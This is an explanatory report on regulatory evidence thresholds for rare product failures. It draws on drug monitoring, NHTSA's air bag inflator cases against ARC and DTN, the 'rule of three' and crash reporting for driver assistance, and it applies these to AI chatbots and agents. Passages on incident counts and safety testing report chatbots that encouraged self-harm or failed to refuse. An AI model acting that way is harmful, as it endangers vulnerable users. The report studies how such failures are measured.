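# How much evidence regulators need before acting on rare failures of deployed AI

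## What counts as a rare failure, and what can a regulator know about it?

Regulators of vehicles, medical devices and medicines keep monitoring products after they go on sale, because no test before sale shows every way a product can hurt people. Each regulator eventually has to decide whether to act or wait when millions of people use a product and a few have reported serious harm. Acting against a product that does not have the suspected problem is a false alarm, and users may lose something that was helping them. If the regulator waits and the problem is real, more people get hurt during the delay, which is the time between the first available evidence and effective action. Governments now face the same decision about frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time), where they have far less practice.

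Most of the practice comes from three systems. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected safety defects in vehicles and can order manufacturers to remedy them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and medical devices, from pacemakers to diagnostic software. Pharmacovigilance is the worldwide practice of monitoring medicines in use. Regulators, companies and monitoring centres collect reports of suspected side effects and search them for harms that nobody knew about when the medicine went on sale.

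A rare failure is one that happens in a very small share of uses, though it may still happen often if people use the product enough. Medicines show why such failures surface late. *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, 2010) reports that most new drugs are approved after a few thousand patients have taken them. A side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will therefore probably first appear in ordinary medical care. Trial patients also tend to have fewer other illnesses than the people who take the drug later, and trials end too soon to catch harms, such as cancer, that take years to appear.

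Counting failures requires first defining them, which is easy enough for a car's brakes but much harder for a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts repeatedly through several language models, collected 9,000 outputs per model, and scored them under three definitions of failure. The strictest counted only harmful output, the next added cases where the model failed to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Because each widening of the definition hurts a different model, a regulator comparing their failure rates has to say which definition it is using.

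Failure and harm are different events as well. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems in use, writes the expected loss from one use as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

If a customer-service agent tries to pay out too large a refund and a separate check blocks the payment, the agent has failed but nobody has lost anything. Harm can also occur without a failure, through misuse or when a system works as its makers intended. Regulators mostly hear about harms, while testers mostly count failures, so inferring one number from the other requires an estimate of how often failures lead to harm.

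### The ladder of action

A regulator usually has several options between doing nothing and taking a product off the market. The mildest is review, in which staff look for patterns in incoming reports. The next is investigation, in which the regulator demands records from the company or commissions studies. A warning tells users about a suspected risk while they go on using the product. A restriction limits who may use it, or for what. Withdrawal, the most severe step, takes it off the market. For medicines, *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from the US government research centre NCATS, lists much the same options: further evaluation, then a changed label, a restriction, a public communication or, rarely, removal. Regulators can skip steps and can return to milder ones.

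A recall, meaning the removal or correction of a product already in use, can fall on different rungs. A software recall may amount to an update, which can leave every user with a working product. Recalls are also not always compulsory. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, which describes the agency's database of device reports, a company may recall a device on its own initiative, after the FDA or a state agency notifies it of a problem, at the FDA's formal request, or under an FDA order.

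Regulators need more evidence for stronger actions, and the largest increase comes between starting an inquiry and forcing a company to do something. A trigger is evidence that makes a regulator start an inquiry. A finding is the formal conclusion that a product is defective or harmful, which permits an order against the company. In pharmacovigilance, the usual trigger is a signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and a harm. CIOMS requires the link to be likely enough to justify "verificatory action", which may verify the signal, refute it or leave it indeterminate. A signal doesn't require proof of cause and effect, and the FDA accepts reports about medicines without proof that the medicine caused the event.

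A regulator that confuses the two standards may demand proof before opening an inquiry and never get it, since the inquiry is how it would obtain the proof. Or it may treat every signal as a verdict, in which case it will condemn many harmless products. In practice, though, the standards are less distinct. Regulators sometimes withdraw a product on weak evidence alone, so they need to know exactly how weak it is. CIOMS cites studies, conducted between 1999 and 2004, in which case reports were the only evidence behind 36% to 50% of the drug withdrawals examined.

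### Why reports do not add up to a rate

Most of what a regulator hears comes from spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of a suspected harm from a user, a professional or a company. The regulator wants to know how often the product causes the harm per use, but four facts make that rate hard to determine.

To judge how common a failure is, a regulator needs to know exposure, the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, counted in doses, miles or conversations. Forty reports of failed brakes suggest a much higher failure rate if 50,000 people own the car than if ten million do. The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year (*MDR Data Files*) but cannot work out from them how common any event is, partly because it doesn't know how often people use each device. Exposure data are even scarcer for AI. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI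 Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on deployment and use do not exist or are not public. They suggest piecing exposure together from partial sources or asking experts for a range, and giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. Withholding the estimate in that case seems right, because a rate with a hundredfold uncertainty in its denominator would support almost any decision.

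Under-reporting also limits what a regulator can know. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive monitoring with those that reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. Information is lost at several stages. In one British survey that CIOMS describes, 54% of patients told their doctor about some or all of their symptoms, the doctors' notes for a sample of these patients contained only 22% of the symptoms, and 0.4% of all symptoms reached the national safety committee.

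Voluntary reporting of drug reactions misses some of the worst harms. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Of 674 cases in six years, 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. The same review cites a single Australian centre where reports were made for 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still call underreporting a major limitation of voluntary reporting.

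A regulator can't estimate total cases by multiplying its reports by a fixed number, because the share of cases that go unreported varies. At 94%, each report stands for about 17 cases, but at 82% it stands for between five and six, and at 98% it stands for 50. Ten reports might therefore mean 56 cases or 500. If the reporting share stays constant, even at an unknown level, a doubling of reports still means a doubling of cases, which is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer to follow trends over time instead of absolute numbers.

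Publicity undermines that remedy. News coverage prompts people to report events they would otherwise have ignored, and CIOMS cites the dispute over the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism as an example of press attention increasing reports of one kind of event. It also lists litigation and consumer grievance as possible sources of spurious reports. So a rising count may mean that the product has become worse, that more people are using it, or that it has received more news coverage.

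This problem is acute in AI incident databases, which mostly collect news stories. Mengesha and colleagues searched one for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations in these entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve entries described individual cases, so the range depends on what an analyst counts in the other six. Three of those were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

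Last comes the background rate, how often the same harm occurs without the product. CIOMS sorts drug reactions by this:

| How often the drug causes the harm | How often it occurs anyway | Example | How hard the link is to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonly | Rarely | Thalidomide and malformed limbs in newborns | Easy, by clinical observation |
| Rarely | Rarely | Aspirin and Reye's syndrome, an illness of the brain and liver | Less easy, by clinical observation |
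| Commonly | Commonly | ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, and cough | Difficult; takes a large observational study |
| Uncommonly | Anywhere from commonly to rarely | Hormone replacement therapy and breast cancer | Very difficult; takes a large clinical trial |
| Rarely | Commonly | None known | Virtually impossible |

The "none known" in the bottom row may mean that such harms are scarce or that nobody can see them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a harm affects one person in 10,000 each year whether or not they use a certain product, and that the product has ten million users and adds one case per million. About 1,000 users would have suffered the harm anyway, and the product adds ten. Chance alone moves a count of 1,000 up or down by about 30 from year to year, so the ten extra cases would not be noticeable in the total.

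Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot has a background rate of this kind, since people also take their own lives without talking to one. An investigator can therefore learn little about the software from a death alone. The transcript is more useful because it records what the chatbot wrote, and a message urging someone towards self-harm is a failure whatever happened next. Regulators can count such messages without adjusting for the background rate, but the count doesn't show how many deaths the messages caused. Drug regulators seldom have anything like a transcript, so they compare reports about one product with reports about others, a method called disproportionality analysis.

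### What a clean record proves

A regulator learns from reports only about failures that somebody noticed. Companies usually respond with evidence of a large number of tests or uses in which nothing went wrong. A regulator can work out fairly exactly how strong that evidence is.

Let p be the true probability of failure in one trial. The chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

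(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and presents it as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. The paper recommends it for n above 30. The approximation is very close, since for a failure rate below one in 1,000 the rule requires 3,000 trials without a failure and Srivastava's exact figure is 2,995. The rule also explains the late discoveries in medicine, because a reaction seen in none of 3,000 trial patients could still have a true rate of one in 1,000.

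The same arithmetic applies to vehicles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, from Kalra and Paddock's work, that showing a matching rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the death rate per mile. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of reliability before release.

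To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot has a failure everyone agrees is serious in fewer than one in a million conversations, a company needs about three million failure-free trials. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total, with no second failure. Even if the true rate is exactly one in a million, the company will see no failures in three million trials about one time in twenty. At a billion conversations a week, that rate would produce an average of 1,000 failures every week.

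A billion conversations a week is a realistic volume. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about a billion conversations a week if each has 17 or 18 messages. By July 2026 OpenAI had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). To bring the bound down to one failure a week, the company would need three billion trials without a failure.

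A service with a billion conversations a week handles about three million of them every half hour. Once a model is in use, the best evidence about its rare failures therefore accumulates in the company's own logs faster than any test programme could produce it, provided that somebody can recognise the failures. Users' reports are a poor substitute. If users reported chatbot failures at the median reporting rate for drug reactions, 1,000 failures a week would produce about 60 reports.

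All of this assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of failing whatever happened in the others, and that they resemble real use. This is sometimes reasonable for chatbots. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that separate tasks can count as separate trials if each starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, but that long conversations and agents that carry memory from task to task break the assumption. Repeating prompts can also mislead, because 100 runs of each of 90 prompts produce 9,000 outputs but little evidence about whether a different prompt would set off the failure.

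A hidden common cause is an even bigger problem. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must pass two steps to complete a dangerous task, with an illustrative one in 1,000 chance of passing each. If the steps are independent, the agent passes both one time in a million. If some unseen condition makes them succeed or fail together, it passes both one time in 1,000. Testing each step separately would not show which case applies.

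Even without a hidden cause, the same clean record can support very different claims. In their worked example, an agent fails ten attempts at each step of a four-step task, forty in all. They ask how many attempts the agent could make once deployed before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is up to 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but ten if it keeps its progress.

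Three million conversations without a failure on last month's model may not show how often the current one fails, because a new version, a new tool or a changed instruction may change the failure rate. Srivastava proposes tying each piece of evidence to the exact configuration that produced it and giving it an expiry date, so that a change cancels only the evidence that depended on the altered part. Nobody has yet tested whether this works in practice.

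## When does the US road safety agency investigate a defect, and what must it prove?

NHTSA has opened an investigation based on two reports. To order a recall, it must formally find that a vehicle or part contains a safety defect. Until April 2026, the agency had not ordered a recall in decades, because manufacturers nearly always recall the product first. Neither step requires a fixed number of failures. NHTSA uses a scoring system to help decide what to investigate, and a short statute and a few court decisions from the 1970s determine what it must prove.

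### From a complaint to an investigation

NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how its Office of Defects Investigation works. Vehicle owners send the office more than 6,000 complaints a month, and staff in the division that covers the manufacturer read them every day. Manufacturers must report claims of death or injury every quarter, along with counts of warranty claims and customer complaints. They must also report a recall of a similar vehicle abroad within five working days.

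Once the data are in, staff set aside complaints that have nothing to do with vehicle safety, such as those about seat upholstery or road surfaces, while statisticians search the manufacturers' figures for outliers. An investigator then gathers whatever bears on a suspected defect, including crash records, photographs and the history of similar vehicles, and scores the issue on a risk matrix. The office has separate matrices for particular hazards, such as loss of steering. In the generic one, frequency rises from level 1 to level 5:

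| Likely injury | Would a driver notice the problem first? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or fatal | Hardly or not at all | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Hardly or not at all | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Severe or fatal | Probably | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Probably | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Not considered | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

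Frequency is a normalised rate of incidents over a set period, so the same number of complaints can score differently for different vehicles. The incidents must also involve a similar part failing in a similar way. A failure that can kill without warning scores at least yellow, however rare it is, while one that causes only minor injuries never scores red.

According to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, the investigator then refers a red issue, or one of "high interest", to a division chief, who takes it to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting. The head of the office makes the final decision on whether to investigate. The office defines a red issue as one that needs investigative action to resolve, but its procedures do not require anyone to open an investigation. The office had not defined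 "high interest", though staff told the auditors that an issue might qualify because of media attention or because it involved driver-assistance technology.

A formal investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for technical documents, complaints and claims. If those don't settle the matter, NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis, which may include vehicle tests, surveys and letters to competing manufacturers. An investigator who then believes there is a defect takes the case to a panel of NHTSA experts, and the agency may request a recall by letter. NHTSA usually begins the statutory process only if the manufacturer refuses. It publishes an initial decision, hears objections, and may then issue a final decision ordering a recall. The Justice Department can sue a manufacturer to compel a recall.

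Many investigations end without a recall. The office closed an investigation into electrical faults in Freightliner trucks because it had received only one report since 2010 and no reports of a crash or injury. It closed another investigation, into slack seat belts in Jeeps and Dodges, because occupants could notice the problem, reports were falling and nobody had attributed an injury to it.

In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, of which 32,482 needed further review. It oversaw 966 recalls that year but counted only 88 formal investigations. The 88 probably includes investigations already under way, since NHTSA reports opening 37 in 2019. Many complaints can concern the same defect, and manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal talks, before NHTSA had opened an investigation, so the small number of investigations does not mean the agency ignored most complaints.

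### Missed deadlines and missing scores

The Inspector General's auditors examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed the office's targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days against a target of 365. Eleven of the 27 were still open, so the final averages must be higher. Seven of eight investigations from 2021 were also late. The preliminary evaluations among them averaged 296 days, but half of the eight were unfinished, so it is hard to tell whether the office had become faster.

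The auditors also looked at 182 issues under review in September 2021. Investigators are supposed to give each issue a priority score to rank it against the others, but 74 had none, including some that involved alleged fires and fuel leaks. The auditors then picked the two top-ranked issues from each of the office's five divisions. More than eight months later, the office was still reviewing five of the ten, and three of those five had red scores but no investigation. Bad record-keeping may explain some of the missing scores, since the office used several databases that could not exchange information, but the lack of investigations into the three red issues is harder to excuse.

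Relying on informal talks with manufacturers risks delay. In one case the office decided against an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. When staff returned to the issue four months later, the manufacturer could not recall discussing it and had done nothing.

Staff blamed the delays on limited resources, a surge in correspondence and slow replies from manufacturers. Yet the office grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021 without opening more investigations. It averaged 18 preliminary evaluations a year from 2015 to 2017 and 17 a year from 2018 to 2021. NHTSA attributes the low number to its regular conversations with manufacturers, which it says lead to more and earlier recalls. The conversations may have that effect, but they leave outsiders with little way of knowing what evidence was enough to start an inquiry. The auditors recommended specific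 guidance on when to open an investigation, and NHTSA agreed.

### What NHTSA must prove

To order a recall, NHTSA must show that the product has a defect and that the defect is related to safety. The Safety Act, which gives the agency its powers, defines a defect broadly, to include any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material". A defect is related to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of an accident, or of death or injury in one. The Act does not define "unreasonable", and the agency relies mainly on three decisions that a federal appeals court in Washington made in government cases against General Motors. NHTSA interprets them in the Federal Register's *Supplemental Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver and Passenger Air Bag Inflators* (2024), which is part of its case against the inflator maker ARC Automotive, so its reading is that of a party to the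 dispute.

In the 1975 decision known as *Wheels*, the court held that if a part should last without replacement, the government can prove a defect by showing a "non-de minimis" number of failures in normal use, meaning more than a trivial number. The number required depends on the part's importance, the circumstances of the failures and, where those don't reveal an obvious defect, how often other makers' parts fail. A bad enough performance record can prove a defect by itself, so NHTSA may order a recall without knowing why the part fails.

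The court in *Wheels* also said that manufacturers need not build parts that never fail, and it described a "commonsense" balancing of safety benefits against economic cost. Companies facing a recall quote that passage to argue that NHTSA must consider what the recall would cost. NHTSA replies that the court was talking about parts that wear out, such as tyres and light bulbs.

The other two decisions, both from 1977, deal with unreasonable risk. In *Pitman Arms*, about a steering part whose failure made drivers lose control, the court held that a defect that makes a vital component fail is an unreasonable risk on its face. It also thought it fair that manufacturers should have to compile data on the causes of such failures. In *Carburetors*, about engine fires, the court said that if the danger is severe enough, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected incidents is too many. It also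 said NHTSA need not wait for injuries, because the purpose of the Act is to prevent injuries from "established defects before they occur".

The word "established" matters because the court could take the defect as given and consider only how much danger it posed. General Motors' carburettors had failed to meet the company's own standards from the beginning. *Carburetors* therefore lowers the number of injuries that NHTSA must expect once it has shown a defect, but not the number of failures it needs to show one. The severity of one car's failure is not evidence that other cars will fail too. NHTSA, however, treats the existence of a defect and its danger as connected, and argues that a low frequency of failure is enough when the failure is severe and comes without warning.

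When companies complained that NHTSA had not applied the risk matrix to ARC's inflators, the agency replied that the matrices help staff decide whether to investigate and are not meant for deciding on recalls.

### Seven ruptures among 51 million inflators

An air bag inflator is a metal canister that fills the bag with gas during a crash. Between 2000 and 2018, ARC and a licensee, Delphi, made about 51 million inflators of one family for vehicles in the United States. Seven are known to have burst there and thrown metal fragments into the car. These ruptures killed one driver and injured at least seven people.

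The first rupture happened in Ohio in January 2009, but the complaint about it is dated December 2014. By then another inflator had burst, in New Mexico. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in July 2015 based on those two cases and soon ordered all manufacturers to report any suspected rupture. It moved to an engineering analysis in August 2016, after an ARC inflator killed a driver in Canada, but did not request a recall until April 2023. ARC refused, calling the seven ruptures random "one-off" manufacturing anomalies that carmakers had already dealt with by recalling the production lots involved. NHTSA answered that inflators kept bursting outside those lots.

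NHTSA bases its case for a shared defect on how ARC and Delphi made the inflators. A machine spins one metal part against another until friction melts the surfaces, then presses them together, which squeezes out waste metal. Gas leaves the inflator through a single hole, so if a loose piece of waste blocks the hole when the air bag fires, the pressure can burst the canister. Photographs of three of the seven ruptured inflators show something in the hole, although General Motors suggested that in one of them it was fabric from a headrest. ARC and General Motors traced a fourth rupture partly to a bad weld. For the other three, NHTSA could say only that a blockage remained possible. In two of them, the burst might have knocked the blockage loose, and in the third, nobody found the piece of the inflator that would have shown it.

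Better evidence came from the factories. At least 23 inflators had burst in similar ways during routine tests. In 2017, ARC began inspecting the inside of every inflator with an automated camera. By March 2023, it had rejected 195,166 of them for excessive debris, which it found on all 20 of its production lines. NHTSA knew of no rupture in an inflator that had passed the inspection.

Opponents of the recall could point to tests in which manufacturers fired 918 inflators from salvage yards and none ruptured. NHTSA objected that most of the inflators were made between 2001 and 2004 and came from only a few brands. A stronger objection is that the sample was too small. By the rule of three, 918 trials without a failure rule out only rates above about one in 306. If the true rate was one in 192,829, as NHTSA estimated, the tests had about a 0.5% chance of producing even one rupture.

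NHTSA also compared ARC's record with that of other makers. It left out Takata, whose inflators were largely under recall already, and found 18 confirmed ruptures of other companies' front air bag inflators. It then excluded ten that happened abroad, six in substandard or imitation products and one in which a tool seemed to have damaged the canister. That left one, against ARC's seven. A company could reasonably object to the agency discarding 17 of 18 cases, though NHTSA left out ARC's four foreign ruptures as well. NHTSA also gave no figure for how often other makers' inflators had deployed, but the rates would be equal only if those inflators had deployed a seventh as often as ARC's, which is hard to believe. A fairer objection is that the maker in the one remaining case recalled all models with its inflator after that rupture, so nobody knows whether there would have been a second.

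### Failures per deployment

ARC wanted NHTSA to divide the seven ruptures by all 51 million inflators, which gives a rate of about one in 7.3 million. NHTSA instead divided by the 1,349,802 inflators it estimated had deployed in crashes between 2000 and 2023. That gives one rupture in 192,829 deployments, about 38 times ARC's rate.

NHTSA is right to count ruptures per deployment when judging whether the inflators are defective, because an inflator that has never deployed has had no chance to rupture in use. Deployments are therefore the measure of exposure for this product. Suppose two companies each have a million inflators on the road and one rupture. The first company's cars are old and have had 20,000 deployments, while the second's are new and have had 1,000. Both companies have the same rupture rate per installed inflator, but the second company's rate per deployment is 20 times as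 high, and many more people will be exposed to that risk as its cars age and crash.

ARC had an argument for calculating the rate per installed inflator. The numbers of inflators and ruptures can both be observed, while NHTSA has to estimate deployments. Its estimate had fallen from 2.6 million to 1.35 million in less than a year, which nearly doubled the rupture rate with no new ruptures. Seven ruptures is also so few that, if they are independent, the data are compatible with any rate from about one in 480,000 to one in 94,000 deployments. But both uncertainties are far smaller than the 38-fold difference between the two rates. The rate per installed inflator is useful instead for comparing the total harm from the defect with the cost of replacing 51 million parts.

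NHTSA expected more ruptures but said nobody could predict in which vehicles. It estimated that another million deployments would produce about five. Several companies argued that the expected number was too low to make the risk unreasonable. Citing *Carburetors*, the agency replied that even a negligible number is too many when the likely result is death or severe injury. It added that it had not needed the statistics and had produced them only because ARC compared seven ruptures with the whole population of inflators.

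The dispute was about whether the seven ruptures revealed one problem or several. In a public comment, Jacqueline Glassman granted that NHTSA might not need a root cause, but argued that it did need some meaningful relationship between the failures before it could infer a problem in the whole class. Five of the seven inflators came from ARC's factory in Mexico and two from Tennessee. The four that burst abroad came from Tennessee and China. Delphi had made about 11 million of the 51 million inflators, and none of the eleven that burst was Delphi's, but these numbers are too small to justify leaving Delphi's out. If every inflator had the same chance of bursting, there would be about an 18% chance that none of the seven American ruptures involved a Delphi inflator. The true figure is probably lower, since Delphi stopped production in 2004 and its older inflators have had longer to deploy.

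In December 2024, more than nine years into the case, NHTSA reconsidered its position after reading comments about manufacturing differences between plants, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The agency said that "further investigation is warranted", including on the proper scope of any recall. According to Fortune (2024), it planned to send more requests for information and, if appropriate, to invite further comment before considering a final decision. NHTSA had still not issued an order against ARC by the end of April 2026, when it issued one for a different inflator. In *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, the law firm Sidley noted how rare that was.

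Direct evidence of what is going wrong inside a part can be stronger grounds for a recall than a count of failures. According to Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026), Honda recalled 810,592 vehicles with Takata inflators in November 2026 although it knew of no ruptures among them. The company's monitoring had found signs that the propellant in some inflators of that type was breaking down. Honda had good reason to take these signs seriously because other Takata inflators had killed 28 people in the United States.

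### Twelve ruptures and no denominator

The inflators in the April 2026 order carry the marking DTN60DB, which appears to refer to the Chinese company Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, or DTN. Unknown importers brought them into the United States, probably illegally. In at least ten of the twelve known ruptures, someone had fitted the inflator as a replacement after an earlier crash had set off the original air bag. Ten drivers died and two suffered severe injuries.

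In this case, the main delay came before NHTSA opened an investigation. The Federal Register's *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* records a first complaint in June 2023, about a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Malibu. By July 2024 NHTSA knew of five ruptures in Malibus with substandard air bags, but in most of them it could not tell who had made the inflators. Some of these were probably among the six "substandard or imitation" cases that it excluded from the ARC comparison that summer. Photographs from three crashes in 2025 showed the DTN marking, and investigators then found it on fragments from earlier crashes. NHTSA had records of eight crashes when it opened an engineering analysis on 21 October 2025, without first doing a preliminary evaluation.

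The process took about six months from there. The agency skipped the recall request letter and the public hearing, and allowed 15 days for comments on its initial decision. It issued the final order on 29 April 2026, 27 days after that decision. Eight of the ten deaths happened after the first complaint, including four after the investigation opened. An earlier start might not have saved all of those drivers, because the importers were unknown and the inflators were already in cars, but an earlier warning would have given owners of repaired cars a reason to check their inflators.

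DTN objected that nobody had proved the inflators caused the deaths, and that the inflators might be counterfeit. NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* cites police and autopsy reports as evidence of the cause, including one that describes a metal object marked "DTN60DB" in the driver's neck. In response to the counterfeit claim, NHTSA said that the Act requires a defect in the product, and that these inflators were defective whoever made them.

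NHTSA could not estimate how many of the inflators were in use, so it had no failure rate, but it pointed out that "all known" DTN60DB inflators involved in a crash had ruptured. This apparent 100% failure rate may partly reflect which inflators get noticed. Investigators examine the fragments when an inflator sends metal into a driver's chest, but nobody has much reason to take the steering wheel apart and read the inflator's code after an air bag works. The record may therefore leave out inflators that worked. It may also leave out ruptures that caused only slight injuries, which could help explain why ten of the twelve known ruptures were fatal, compared with one of ARC's seven.

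But the order doesn't depend on the 100% figure. If DTN's inflators had deployed 1,200 times, the rupture rate would be one in 100. If they had deployed 120,000 times, it would be one in 10,000, still about 19 times ARC's rate. Matching ARC's rate would take 2.3 million deployments, more than 51 million ARC inflators had in over two decades. That isn't credible for illegally imported parts made in 2021 and 2022. NHTSA could be sure that the inflators were far worse than ordinary ones without knowing how many there were.

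The agency also faced less opposition in the DTN case than in the ARC case. Thirteen carmakers stood to recall vehicles with ARC's inflators, and several contested the evidence in detail. The DTN decision drew three comments, one irrelevant and one broadly supportive, and DTN had stopped answering NHTSA's requests for information. So the order came quickly both because the evidence was strong and because almost no one had the means to dispute it.

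The order requires every manufacturer and importer of the inflators to notify owners and provide a remedy, but NHTSA doesn't know who the importers are. In practice, the order mainly bans sales and cannot remove inflators already installed in steering wheels. *Eleventh US motorist death tied to banned Chinese air bag component* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that another driver died in Dallas on 27 August 2026, in a Chevrolet Equinox, a model in which NHTSA had not previously seen one of these inflators rupture. *Deadly replacement air bags may not show up in VIN recall searches* (News 12, 2026) reports NHTSA's warning that owners who search by vehicle identification number may not find the inflators, presumably because a repair shop installed them after the car left the factory.

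## How have these tests been applied to automated driving?

Nobody knows which steering wheels contain DTN's inflators, but a company that makes driving software usually knows which version each car is running and can replace it over the air. If the car keeps good logs, the company can also see what the software did in the seconds before a crash. NHTSA applies the same legal tests to software as to inflators, but these differences affect what evidence it can get and how quickly a recall can follow.

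### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order, which covers two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

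| Deadline | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, plus any crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow |
| The 15th of the following month | Nothing | Other crashes with likely property damage above $1,000, or below it if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved |

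A news story or a lawsuit about a crash is enough to start the reporting deadline, and the company must report the crash even if it hasn't verified the facts. Some commenters wanted independent checks on the reports, but NHTSA refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) because checks would delay the information. An unverified allegation is weak evidence, but NHTSA only needs it to decide which crashes to look into.

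The 2025 amendment loosened the order. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that lead only to a tow, such as when a Tesla on FSD leaves the road and needs a tow truck, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. The $1,000 threshold for automated driving is new, but it mostly exempts minor bumps in which another driver hits the robotaxi. In 2026, NHTSA kept the order "in its current form", and it plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

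NHTSA expects about 9,100 first reports a year, but it can't calculate a crash rate from these alone because companies need not disclose how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. The agency declined to require mileage in 2026, saying that the reporting order is an "early-warning mechanism" and that it can ask for mileage once it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near misses, so the order doesn't cover a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

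The number of crashes a company reports also depends on how many it can detect. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. The National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate accidents but cannot order recalls, investigated fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia that involved Ford's driver assistance. It criticised the lack of any federal requirement to record data and manufacturers' poor awareness of such crashes (NTSB 2026). Ranking companies by reported crashes alone would therefore penalise those that monitor their cars best.

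However, good data transmission doesn't guarantee prompt reports. Tesla didn't report a fatal FSD crash from November 2023 until June 2024. That delay alone doesn't prove a violation, because the deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash. But NHTSA later opened an audit because Tesla had been reporting crashes "several months or more" after they occurred. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

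Outsiders see even less, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. An outside researcher would need these items to work out whether several crashes had the same cause. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) described three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly on, and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records.

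### When software is the defective part

In an enforcement guidance bulletin, which has no legal force of its own, NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply defect law to automated driving. The agency treats software, including updates and products that owners add later, as motor vehicle equipment, so it can seek a recall of software just as it can of a mechanical part. A manufacturer's failure to provide secure updates may itself be a defect if it creates a safety risk.

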